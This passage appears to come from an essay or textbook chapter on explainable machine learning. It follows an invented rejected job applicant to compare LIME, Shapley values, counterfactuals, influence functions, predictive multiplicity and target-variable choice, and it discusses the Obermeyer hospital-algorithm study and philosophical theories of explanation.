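| Feature | Nora | Average applicant | LIME weight | Shapley value | Change that would suffice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in longest job | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 more years |
| Years of experience | 6 | 5 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 2 more years |
| Years of career gap | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | None |

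The career gap is Nora's second most important feature and experience the third when they are ranked by the size of their LIME weights. Ranking them by the size of their Shapley values reverses their order. Neither ranking is mistaken, because a LIME weight describes how one more year would change her score, while a Shapley value describes how far a feature moves her score from the average.

Real models produce much larger disagreements. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one had often found that two methods explained the same prediction differently. The data scientists minded when methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, or in which direction. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted a past bankruptcy towards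 the refusal and another counted it against. Differences in the numbers themselves concerned them less, since 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images. One model was a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was worse for text, which has more features. For images, it depended on whether the methods worked on patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, while two other methods that worked on single pixels had a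 correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is the harmless kind in Nora's table, since the six methods measure different things. It still causes trouble because people act on the explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An employer who tells Nora "the main reason was your career gap" has probably not decided which meaning of "main" it intends.

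Even a single method can also give inconsistent results. Wachter and colleagues found that local approximations of LIME's type can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

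### Attributions and what-if questions

Nora's −1.0 may not mean that a longer stay in one job would have helped her, though many people would read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferences of this kind can fail for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, when features do not interact, each receives the value it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

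Two invented models show how the inference goes wrong. In the first, company X's formula, 2 years in one job earn 1.0 points, 3 years earn 1.5 and 4 years earn 2.0. The second gives the same points for 2 and 4 years, but only 0.6 for 3 years. If applicants receive 2.0 points for this feature on average under both models, Nora's Shapley value for it is −1.0 under both. A third year would gain her 0.5 points in the first model and lose her 0.4 in the second, but she cannot tell from the Shapley value which model she is facing.

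Bilodeau and colleagues show that for sufficiently flexible models, which include most practical neural networks, attributions alone cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. Their standard is severe because a way of reading attributions must work for every model in the group, so the theorem does not mean that SHAP misleads half of all job applicants. But they also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Such failures also matter outside hiring. In a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's overall survival results, but a value of zero does not in general show this.

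This problem doesn't arise with linear models. An analyst who knows that company X's formula is linear can divide Nora's −1.0 by her two-year shortfall to recover the weight of 0.5. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether a third year would help, the analyst can change the 2 on Nora's application to a 3 and see the new score.

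Counterfactual explanations share this advantage. If someone runs the altered application through the model and it passes, then it is true of that model that the application would have passed, whatever the model's shape. Their weakness is that someone has to choose which one to give.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed where these fail. For the company with the bonus point, it would be natural to credit one point to the degree and the licence together instead of half a point to each.

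### Explanations from someone with an interest in the outcome

A dishonest developer could design a model so that post-hoc explanations hide how it makes decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants to build models that decided purely by race or gender but looked harmless when someone applied LIME or SHAP. They report that standard versions of both methods did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases. Counterfactual methods, including the original one, are also vulnerable, according to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). Neither paper offers evidence that a company has done this. Researchers are still looking for defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) is one recent attempt to protect LIME and SHAP.

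In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposed interests. Nora's case is adversarial if she might challenge the decision, since the company would prefer an explanation that gives her nothing to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that a company doesn't need to cheat to get such an explanation. It can choose the method, its settings, the model itself and the people the method compares her with.

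Changing only the comparison group can change the main reason an explanation gives. Suppose company X compares Nora only with applicants from rival firms, who average 3 years in their longest job, 8 years of experience and a half-year gap. Her Shapley values become −0.5, −0.6 and −0.2. Experience, which counted in her favour before, now counts most against her, although her application and the formula are the same and both explanations are factually correct.

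Bordt and colleagues measured some of this freedom on public datasets. In a dataset describing German borrowers by 20 features, a common type of black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For one typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. SHAP's explanations of a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were also hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same type of classifier trained on random labels. Several of these results are single illustrations, so they do not show how often such things happen. The number of counterfactuals is harder to dismiss, because a company could choose among more than 100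 true explanations for each person.

They conclude that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision. This is plausible, but it doesn't make every explanation equally good. A company that told Nora she would have got the job without her career gap would be saying something false. The more serious problem is that the company can choose which true explanations to give her.

Bordt and colleagues argue that even to check whether the company's explanations match the model, an outside examiner would need permission to query it, and an examiner with that permission would do better to ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly. The argument is strong for examiners, but it does little to help Nora, who cannot query the model and may have no information besides the explanation, although she is also the person least able to tell a fair selection from a self-serving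 one.

### Rationalisations or idealised models?

Some critics think that post-hoc methods could not explain a black box even if used honestly. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine in 2021, called the advantage of such methods "fool's gold" because the reasons they supply need not be the actual reasons for a prediction. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and tries to state it in its strongest form. In this version, a LIME explanation computes a different function from the black box and reproduces the black box's outputs imperfectly. An explanation with both faults probably does not provide much understanding, so the objection concludes that post-hoc explanations do not provide much understanding.

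Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, which is false, and its predictions are accurate only in certain conditions. Students who learn it still come to understand something about why pressure rises with temperature. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. These falsehoods make a model simple enough to follow, mark some factors as unimportant, and remove real influences that would hide the pattern of interest. Fleisher argues that LIME does the same when it replaces a network with a short linear equation and sets most features to zero.

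This answers the objection that an explanation is worthless in principle just because it differs from the black box. The objection is also weaker against counterfactuals, which do not replace the black box with a second model.

But the comparison with science can also support the opposite conclusion. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same comparison, and it underlies their warning about local approximations. Engineers can use Newton's physics safely because they know where it is inaccurate. Someone who receives a local approximation without knowing its limits can't use it as safely. Fleisher's point about marking factors as unimportant has a similar weakness. It works in physics because a competent user immediately sees that the assumption is false and understands why it is there. If Nora's explanation gave her career gap a weight of zero, she would believe that the gap did not matter.

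Fleisher concedes that many current uses of post-hoc explanations may be poorly supported, citing the disagreement between methods and the work of Slack and colleagues. He would judge each explanation as scientists judge a model, by whether it fits the evidence and predicts well. Company X could meet that standard by testing its explanations against new queries, but few rejected applicants could tell whether it had done so.

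More recently, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a narrower case for these methods as tools for science, where an explanation suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test. The defence covers only models that researchers can freely inspect and excludes proprietary systems, so it would not cover a secret hiring model. The paper also reports results that count against the methods. Studies from 2024 and 2025 proved that producing explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general solution. Another study from 2024 found that many popular methods do not give stable explanations.

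### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Even a faithful explanation is easy to misread, because "her short stay in one job caused the rejection" can be a claim about the model or about the world. As a claim about the model, it means that changing only the 2 on Nora's application to 3.2 would bring the score to 3. Anyone with access to the model can test this in seconds. Fleisher relies on an account of causation, similar to the one Yao uses, under which such a claim about the model is genuinely causal.

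In practice, Nora cannot change one entry without changing others. If she is still in her longest job, another year there also adds a year of experience, so her score rises by 0.8 points instead of 0.5. She would reach 3 after nine months, not 1.2 years. If she moves to a new employer for two years, her longest job will still have lasted two years, and she will reach 3 through experience alone. This all assumes that company X still uses the same formula when she applies again.

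Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the features as independent and uses no causal model. They defend this partly by arguing that counterfactuals help people find errors in their data. If company X had typed 2 when Nora wrote 3.2, correcting the mistake would change only that entry, as in the counterfactual. They add that an accurate causal model is very hard to build, let alone explain to a lay person. Both points are reasonable, but they support using counterfactuals to contest a decision more than to plan a career.

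An explanation of a model's decision can miss real-world causes that are absent from the model's data. Bordt and colleagues imagine a system that diagnoses a disease from age, blood pressure and similar data. An explanation might give age as the cause when the real cause was smoking, which nobody recorded. Nora may have left her longest job after two years because the employer went bankrupt, but no explanation of her score could mention that, since the formula has no input for it.

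These methods also can't show whether staying in one job makes someone a better employee. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it represents, and thinks the first can lead to the second only with further evidence. The weight of 0.5 might reflect a lasting habit of staying in jobs, or it might equally reflect that many past employees with short earlier jobs had temporary contracts at company X and had to leave when those ended. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals would give Nora the same results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to examine those employees' records and find out what the company had chosen to predict.

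## What do the data, the target and the design add to the explanation?

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations all start from the finished model. Finding out what the design contributed to a decision requires changing the design while keeping the applicant the same. Company X's scoring formula is small enough for this to be done by hand. The target variable comes first, because every weight in the formula depends on it.

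### Predicting something else

Suppose the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 came from training on length of stay. Former employees who had once held a job for a long time also tended to stay long at company X, so years in the longest job received the largest weight. Now the company keeps the same former employees, the same three facts about each of them and the same training method, but it replaces length of stay with the performance ratings that managers gave them. Training produces a new formula:

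score = 0.1 × (years in longest job) + 0.6 × (years of experience) − 0.1 × (years of career gap)

Nora's longest job still lasted 2 years, and she still has 6 years of experience and a one-year gap. Her score is now 0.2 + 3.6 − 0.1 = 3.7. The threshold is still 3, so the company hires her.

Using a threshold of 3 for both formulas is fair because the second doesn't simply give everyone more points. The average applicant scores 3.3 on the first and 3.35 on the second, and some applicants score lower on the second. Someone whose only job lasted four years, with no gap, scores 3.2 when the company predicts length of stay and 2.8 when it predicts performance, so this applicant is rejected after the switch to predicting performance, even though the same switch gets Nora the job.

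Nora's Shapley values change as well. Under the first formula they were −1.0 for her longest job, +0.3 for experience and −0.2 for the gap. Under the second they are −0.2, +0.6 and −0.05. Both sets are accurate about their own model. If the company tells Nora that her short stay in one job was the main reason for her rejection, that is true, but only because the company had decided that a good employee is one who stays. It could add, "We predict how long people will stay, not how well they will work." Nora can follow this design explanation without any mathematics.

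Changing the target doesn't change the decision for every applicant. The company rejects an applicant with two years of experience, a longest job of one year and a one-year gap under both formulas, with a score of 0.7 on the first and 1.2 on the second. Performance ratings aren't necessarily a better target either. If managers underrated women, a model trained on their ratings would learn to underrate women too.

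### Describing the person differently

Suppose Nora spent her year out of work nursing her father. Company X's application form has a box for years of work and a box for years of career gap, and she entered the year as a gap. If the company counted care as experience, she would have 7 years of experience and no gap. The original formula would then give her a score of 1.0 + 2.1 = 3.1, and she would get the job.

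A counterfactual explanation would not have told her this, because the method searches for changes to her answers, not to the form. Nora would score 3.1 if the company changed the form and kept the formula. If the company reclassified care for all its former employees and then retrained, the weights would probably change too.

The data may have no field for an important fact, such as the bankruptcy of Nora's old employer. Post-hoc methods miss such a fact, but a representational explanation can show her that the company left it out.

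Kasirzadeh's 2019 paper describes a 96-year-old man who went before a Rhode Island judge that year for speeding in a school zone. He explained that he had been driving his 63-year-old son, who had cancer, to the doctor, and the judge dismissed the ticket and called him "a good man". Kasirzadeh doubts that anyone could represent such considerations in a neural network. Her doubt was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, because language models can take a defendant's whole statement as input. Still, a system with three numerical inputs can't take account of a sick son or father unless its designers thought to include that information in the inputs.

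### Weighing two kinds of mistake

The objective can also change the decision. Suppose company X has a model that estimates the probability p that an applicant will do well. The company can make two mistakes: it can hire someone who does badly, at a cost B, or turn away someone who would have done well, at a cost M. If it hires the applicant, its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. If it rejects the applicant, its expected cost is p × M. Hiring is the cheaper choice when

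(1 − p) × B < p × M

Adding p × B to both sides gives B < p × (B + M), so the rule is:

hire if p > B / (B + M)

Suppose Nora's probability of doing well is 0.6. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good one, the threshold is 3/4 and the company rejects her. Hiring her would have an expected cost of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while rejecting her has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold falls to 1/2 and the company hires her, because the expected cost of hiring her is then 0.4 and that of rejecting her is still 0.6. The estimate of how well she would do is the same in both cases.

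The company can apply the cost ratio after training, as a threshold, or build it into the loss function by penalising one kind of error three times as heavily as the other. If the ratio is built into the loss function, it affects all the weights but appears nowhere in the finished model, which might output only "yes" or "no". A list of influential features would not reveal it. Yet Nora could easily understand the ratio, and she might object to it. It means that the company would rather turn away two good applicants than hire one bad one, and it does not take into account what Nora loses by not getting the job.

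Like the loss function, the ratio does not explain why the company preferred Aron, because if his probability is 0.8, he gets the post at either ratio. But if Aron had not applied and the company had left the post empty, the ratio would be what Nora needed to know.

Other mathematical choices can matter too. Choosing between squared and absolute error changed the result for the applicant who resembled three past employees. Kasirzadeh also cites a comparison of two network designs for classifying images, where switching designs sometimes changed the output considerably. These choices are harder to explain to an applicant than a cost ratio, because they don't correspond to anything the company wants.

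### Tracing a rejection to past employees

In that example, the applicant's success depended on one former employee's record. The model predicted 25 months, the average of stays of 10, 14 and 51 months, and the applicant passed. If the company deletes the record of the employee who stayed 51 months and retrains the model, the prediction drops to 12 months and the applicant fails.

Deleting a record and retraining is the most direct way to measure its effect, but a company with 10,000 records would have to train 10,000 models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function estimates what would happen without a given record, and it needs only the model that the company already has. Koh and Liang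 apply it to the model's error on a test case. Nobody knows how long Nora would have stayed, so it is simpler here to apply it to her score:

change in Nora's score without employee z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on employee z's record, measures how strongly that record pulls on each weight. With squared error, there is no pull if the model already predicts z perfectly. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse gives a pull more effect in directions where moving the weights adds little to the loss on the other employees' records. ∇f(x) measures how Nora's score changes as the weights move, and n is the number of employees.

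With the three past employees, the model effectively has one weight, the predicted number of months. So ∇f is 1, H is 2, and the gradient for the employee who stayed 51 months is −2 × (51 − 25) = −52. The formula gives (1/3) × 1 × (1/2) × (−52), or about −8.7 months, while the true change is −13. The estimate is too small because the formula treats removing a record as a tiny change, but here the record is a third of the data. In this model, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 employees it would be 0.1% too small.

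Koh and Liang checked their method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took a digit that the model had misread, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model with each image removed, one at a time. The estimates closely matched the real changes. They also showed that influence differs from similarity. One picture of a 7 in the training data made the model less likely to recognise another 7. Likewise, the former employee who most resembles Nora may not be the one whose record lowered her score the most.

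The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) investigates why the estimates often match retraining poorly in such networks. A network retrained from new random weights can settle on a different solution. Engineers also tend to stop training early, so some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than the missing record. To make H invertible, practitioners add a term that in effect keeps the weights close to their current values.

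Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give good answers to a different question, which is how the predictions would change if someone removed a record while keeping the model otherwise close to what it is now. This helps an engineer looking for mistyped records. It helps Nora less if she wants to know whether the company would have hired her had it never collected certain records, because that question is about a model trained from the beginning without them.

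Looking at one record at a time can also hide the effect of a group. Suppose 1,000 past employees had histories like Nora's, and the 400 on temporary contracts left after 6 months while the other 600 stayed 34 months. A model that predicts the average gives Nora 22.8 months, which is below the 24-month threshold. Deleting any one temporary worker raises her prediction by less than 0.02 months, so no single record seems to matter. Deleting all 400 raises it by 11.2 months, to 34, but the 400 separate effects add up to only about 6.7 months. A good explanation from the training data would therefore mention the temporary contracts and not name any individual.

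Recent evidence from much larger models is mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the text and others on the text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. By comparing the models, they identified what a model had learned from those sentences, then checked whether influence functions ranked the same sentences highly.

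On average they did, but the top ten results varied widely. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern in "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was only 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. When the models were trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France.

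Some of these apparent misses may be real influences, since a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". A hiring model with three inputs is also far simpler than a language model, so the estimates should work better for it. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes in attribution could lead to unwarranted blame. Company X should not tell Nora that she lost the job because of a particular former employee based on an influence score alone.

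### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even retraining on the same data can change a decision, because training usually starts from random weights and draws records in a random order. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat each trained model as one draw from the range of models that the same data could have produced. In a small experiment, they found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between training runs. A method that measures only averages would miss the second point's importance.

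Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about the same accuracy make different predictions for the same person. Suppose company X is choosing between two rules. One accepts anyone whose longest job lasted at least 3 years, and the other accepts anyone with at least 5 years of experience. Each classifies 80 out of 100 past employees correctly, but they make different mistakes. Nora fails the first rule and passes the second, and the company has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either rule.

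The accuracy of two such rules limits how often they can disagree. When one predicts yes and the other predicts no, exactly one is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two rules that are each 80% accurate can disagree about at most 40% of people, and two that are each 95% accurate can disagree about at most 10%. They might also agree about everyone, so the company has to compare their predictions to find out how often they disagree.

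Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured the problem on the COMPAS data about defendants. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but made a different prediction for more than 17% of the defendants. For 44% of the defendants, the prediction depended on which of the competing models one chose. The two diabetes models that Bordt and colleagues compared disagreed less, on 6% of their predictions. The rate depends on the data and on how much accuracy one is willing to give up, so we can't tell from these figures how many job applicants are in Nora's position.

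Marx and colleagues found this problem in linear models, so it is not confined to neural networks. Using interpretable models, as Rudin advises, does not remove it. If company X publishes its formula, Nora can see how it produced 2.4, but she can't see that the company could have chosen another, equally accurate formula that would have got her the job.

Suppose the choice between two such models depended on the random starting weights. "Your longest job was too short" would still be a faithful explanation of the model the company used, but it would not explain why the company used that model, which might be due only to chance. The company could tell Nora something more useful if it retrained the model 100 times. If 95 of the models rejected her, her features would account for the result fairly well. If 50 did, the company would have no good reason to treat the rejection as a finding about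 her, and it could ask a person to look at her application. The number of rejections is easy to understand, although it comes from facts about training that a feature-based explanation leaves out.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted costs

The best evidence about the effect of a target comes from medicine. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Outside researchers can usually only guess at how such a product works, but this team had its inputs, its objective, its scores and records of the patients' health. The data covered 6,079 Black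 and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its target variable was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

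The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore tended to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

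To measure the effect on who got extra care, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the disparity was, but it does not come from a model with a different target.

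The researchers tested the target separately. They trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. These were the results for the patients whom each model placed in its top 3%:

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
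| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The researchers kept the patients, the features and the training method the same, so the result strongly supports Kasirzadeh's premise that design choices determine outputs.

Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores.

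The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. A hospital may be able to compare possible targets with far fewer records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, with equal numbers from each race, was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table.

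Obermeyer and colleagues expect the same problem elsewhere, for example in hiring algorithms that predict supervisors' ratings, which race and gender bias can distort. Company X would therefore have to examine its managers' ratings for such bias before using them in place of length of stay.

The inputs also matter more when the target is a stand-in for something else. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case and examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model selects. An extra input could do harm if, to use an invented example, two patients are equally sick but one lives two hours from the hospital and goes there less often. If the designers add distance to the inputs, the model will predict her costs more accurately and move her down the list, although she needs just as much help.

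Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, think a feature-based explanation for a Black patient who narrowly missed a place would probably have pointed to her costs without exposing the racial bias. They did not run such a method on the algorithm, but their prediction is plausible because race was not an input, so no method could have attributed any of her score to it. A counterfactual explanation might have been that she would have got a place if her care had cost $2,000 more the year before. This could be true of the model, but she might wonder why spending more would make her sicker. To answer that, she would need to know that the algorithm ranked patients by expected cost.

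One sentence can tell her this, and she needs no technical knowledge to understand it. The hospital case is therefore a good reason to include the target even in a short explanation for a lay person. It is a weaker reason to include the rest of the mathematics, since Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that fixing the bias required only a new target, not a new way of fitting the model. Their results also concern groups, so to find out whether this patient missed out on a place because of the choice of target, someone would have to compare her rank in a model that predicts cost with her rank in one that predicts illness.

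## Which facts can explain a decision: causes, mathematics or social structure?

Somebody chose the hospital algorithm's target, and different patients would have received help if the target had been different. Kasirzadeh's full explanation also includes facts that nobody chose, such as the chain rule of calculus. She treats explanations that rest on such facts as non-causal, meaning they cite a mathematical or structural fact instead of a cause. Philosophers disagree about whether events have any non-causal explanations. If events have none, the maximalist may have to drop some facts from the explanation of Nora's rejection.

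### From laws to causes

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements that include a law. Kasirzadeh calls this too permissive, because it allows irrelevant generalisations. In a standard example, a man takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes these pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce the result from a true generalisation, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Hempel's account also gets the direction of explanation wrong. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length as easily as the length from the height, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

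*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) recounts how counterexamples like the flagpole led many philosophers to put causes at the centre of explanation. Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that we understand an event when we see which mechanisms produced it. For Salmon, a causal process can carry a mark from place to place, as a rolling ball carries a scratch and a moving shadow does not. Michael Strevens added in 2008 that a cause explains an event only if it made a difference to it. The moon pulls on a falling vase, but the vase would break without the moon, so the moon is not part of the explanation. For the same reason, the man's birth control pills do not explain why he does not become pregnant.

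In 2021 Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that several of these accounts, including Hempel's and Salmon's, already fit neural networks. On their version of Hempel, the network's weights serve as the laws and Nora's features as the particular facts, and her 19 months follow by deduction. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects, rightly it seems, that a law has to be general, while the weights of one network are a long list of particular facts. Páez also claims that nobody can verify the values in the hidden layers. This is less convincing, since company X can open the file and read them, even though it cannot say what they mean.

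According to Páez, Salmon's account fits no better because the nodes of a network pass numbers to each other rather than physical marks. The computer running the network does contain causal processes, but Nora would learn even less from a record of its electrical signals than from the weights.

### Strawberries and bridges

Lange thinks that causes cannot explain everything. In one of his examples, a mother fails every time she tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. Each failure has causes, such as the order in which she hands out the fruit, but no other order would have worked, because 23 is not divisible by three.

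In another example, the mathematician Leonhard Euler considered in 1735 whether anyone could cross all seven bridges in the town of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. The bridges joined four areas of land. A walker who passes through an area arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, and so uses up its bridges in pairs. Only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges, so there can be at most two such areas. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the others had three, so all four had an odd number. This mathematical fact explains why nobody ever managed the walk, which an account of the walkers' routes or motives would not.

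An explanation can use mathematics and still be causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, nearly everyone accepts that mathematics can represent causes, as when it helps to explain why Halley's comet takes 75 years to complete its orbit. Physicists need an integral to find the electric field near a charged wire, but Lange likewise counts this as an ordinary explanation. In his view, a distinctively mathematical explanation shows that, given the set-up of the task, the result was more inevitable than any causal law could make it.

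Most of the arithmetic in Nora's case resembles the arithmetic of the wire. Her score of 2.4 is a sum that only records what company X's formula does with her features. But some rejections fit Lange's pattern. An applicant with three years of experience cannot have held one job for longer than three years, so company X's formula gives her at most 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.4 points, and the threshold is 3. She would have failed however she had divided those years between employers. This is worth telling her, because a counterfactual method that treats the features as independent might give 4.2 years in one job as enough to pass.

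Bradford Skow defends causal explanation against examples like the bridges by broadening it to include information about what it would have taken for something else to happen. Euler's proof provides such information, since one more bridge between two of the areas would have made the walk possible. Skow's reply keeps the bridges within the causal account, but he uses "causal" so broadly that the two sides have little left to disagree about.

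Craver and Povich (2017) object in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that Lange's account ignores direction. Suppose another mother has shared her strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. It follows with mathematical certainty that she did not start with 23. But her success doesn't explain why she did not have 23, which depends on how many she bought. This is the flagpole problem again, and mathematical necessity alone cannot solve it. According to Povich's *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, Lange replied in 2018 that his account can exclude these reversals because the empirical fact plays a different role in them.

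It may not be necessary to choose among these kinds of facts. Andersen argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* that a more precise description of what needs explaining often reveals causal and non-causal explanations that complement each other. Suppose a mother tries repeatedly to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children, and the eldest ends up with the last two. The eldest perhaps got them because she asked, while every attempt at an even split failed because 23 is not a multiple of three.

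### Explaining a result by its being the best

Kasirzadeh also relies on optimality explanations, which account for something by showing that it is the best or most stable of the possibilities. A well-known example from biology explains why many species have about as many males as females. If males were rarer, each male would on average have more offspring than each female, so parents who tended to have sons would have more grandchildren, and the numbers would even out. The explanation works whatever ratio the population started from, so there is no need to trace the population's history. Angela Potochnik, whom Kasirzadeh cites, connected optimality models with this kind of generality in 2007, and Collin Rice argued in 2015 that such explanations are non-causal.

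Kasirzadeh's example is software that draws up nurses' schedules. Suppose a ward needs one nurse on each of seven nights. Ana costs £200 a night, Ben costs £240, and neither may work more than four nights. The cheapest schedule gives Ana four nights and Ben three, at a cost of £1,520. Kasirzadeh says the schedule is partly due to the simplex method, a standard procedure for such problems. But any correct method would have given Ben three nights, so the costs and the limit on nights explain his schedule.

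Some predictions can be explained in the same way. The model trained on three employees who stayed 10, 14 and 51 months predicts 25 months, because no other prediction has a smaller mean squared error. The three squared errors add up to 1,022 at 25 months and to 1,025 at either 24 or 26. If training runs properly, it will end at 25 whether it starts from 0 months or from 100. The three records and the choice of squared error therefore explain the prediction, whatever steps training took to reach it.

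A deep network like company X's is different because it is trained by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, as Räz (2024) notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. Researchers still do not know why it so often gets close. Saying that the network minimises squared error therefore does not settle why Nora's prediction was 19 months.

### What the chain rule cannot tell Nora

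Kasirzadeh's most ambitious claim is that mathematical facts which hold for all such networks help explain a single decision. Her main example is backpropagation, whose equations follow from the chain rule. Take a model with one weight, w, which predicts an employee's stay by multiplying w by the years in the longest job. One past employee had a longest job of 2 years and stayed 12 months, so the loss is (2w − 12)². By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

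2 × (2w − 12) × 2

When w is 5, the prediction is 10 months and the rate is −8. Since the rate is negative, training should raise w.

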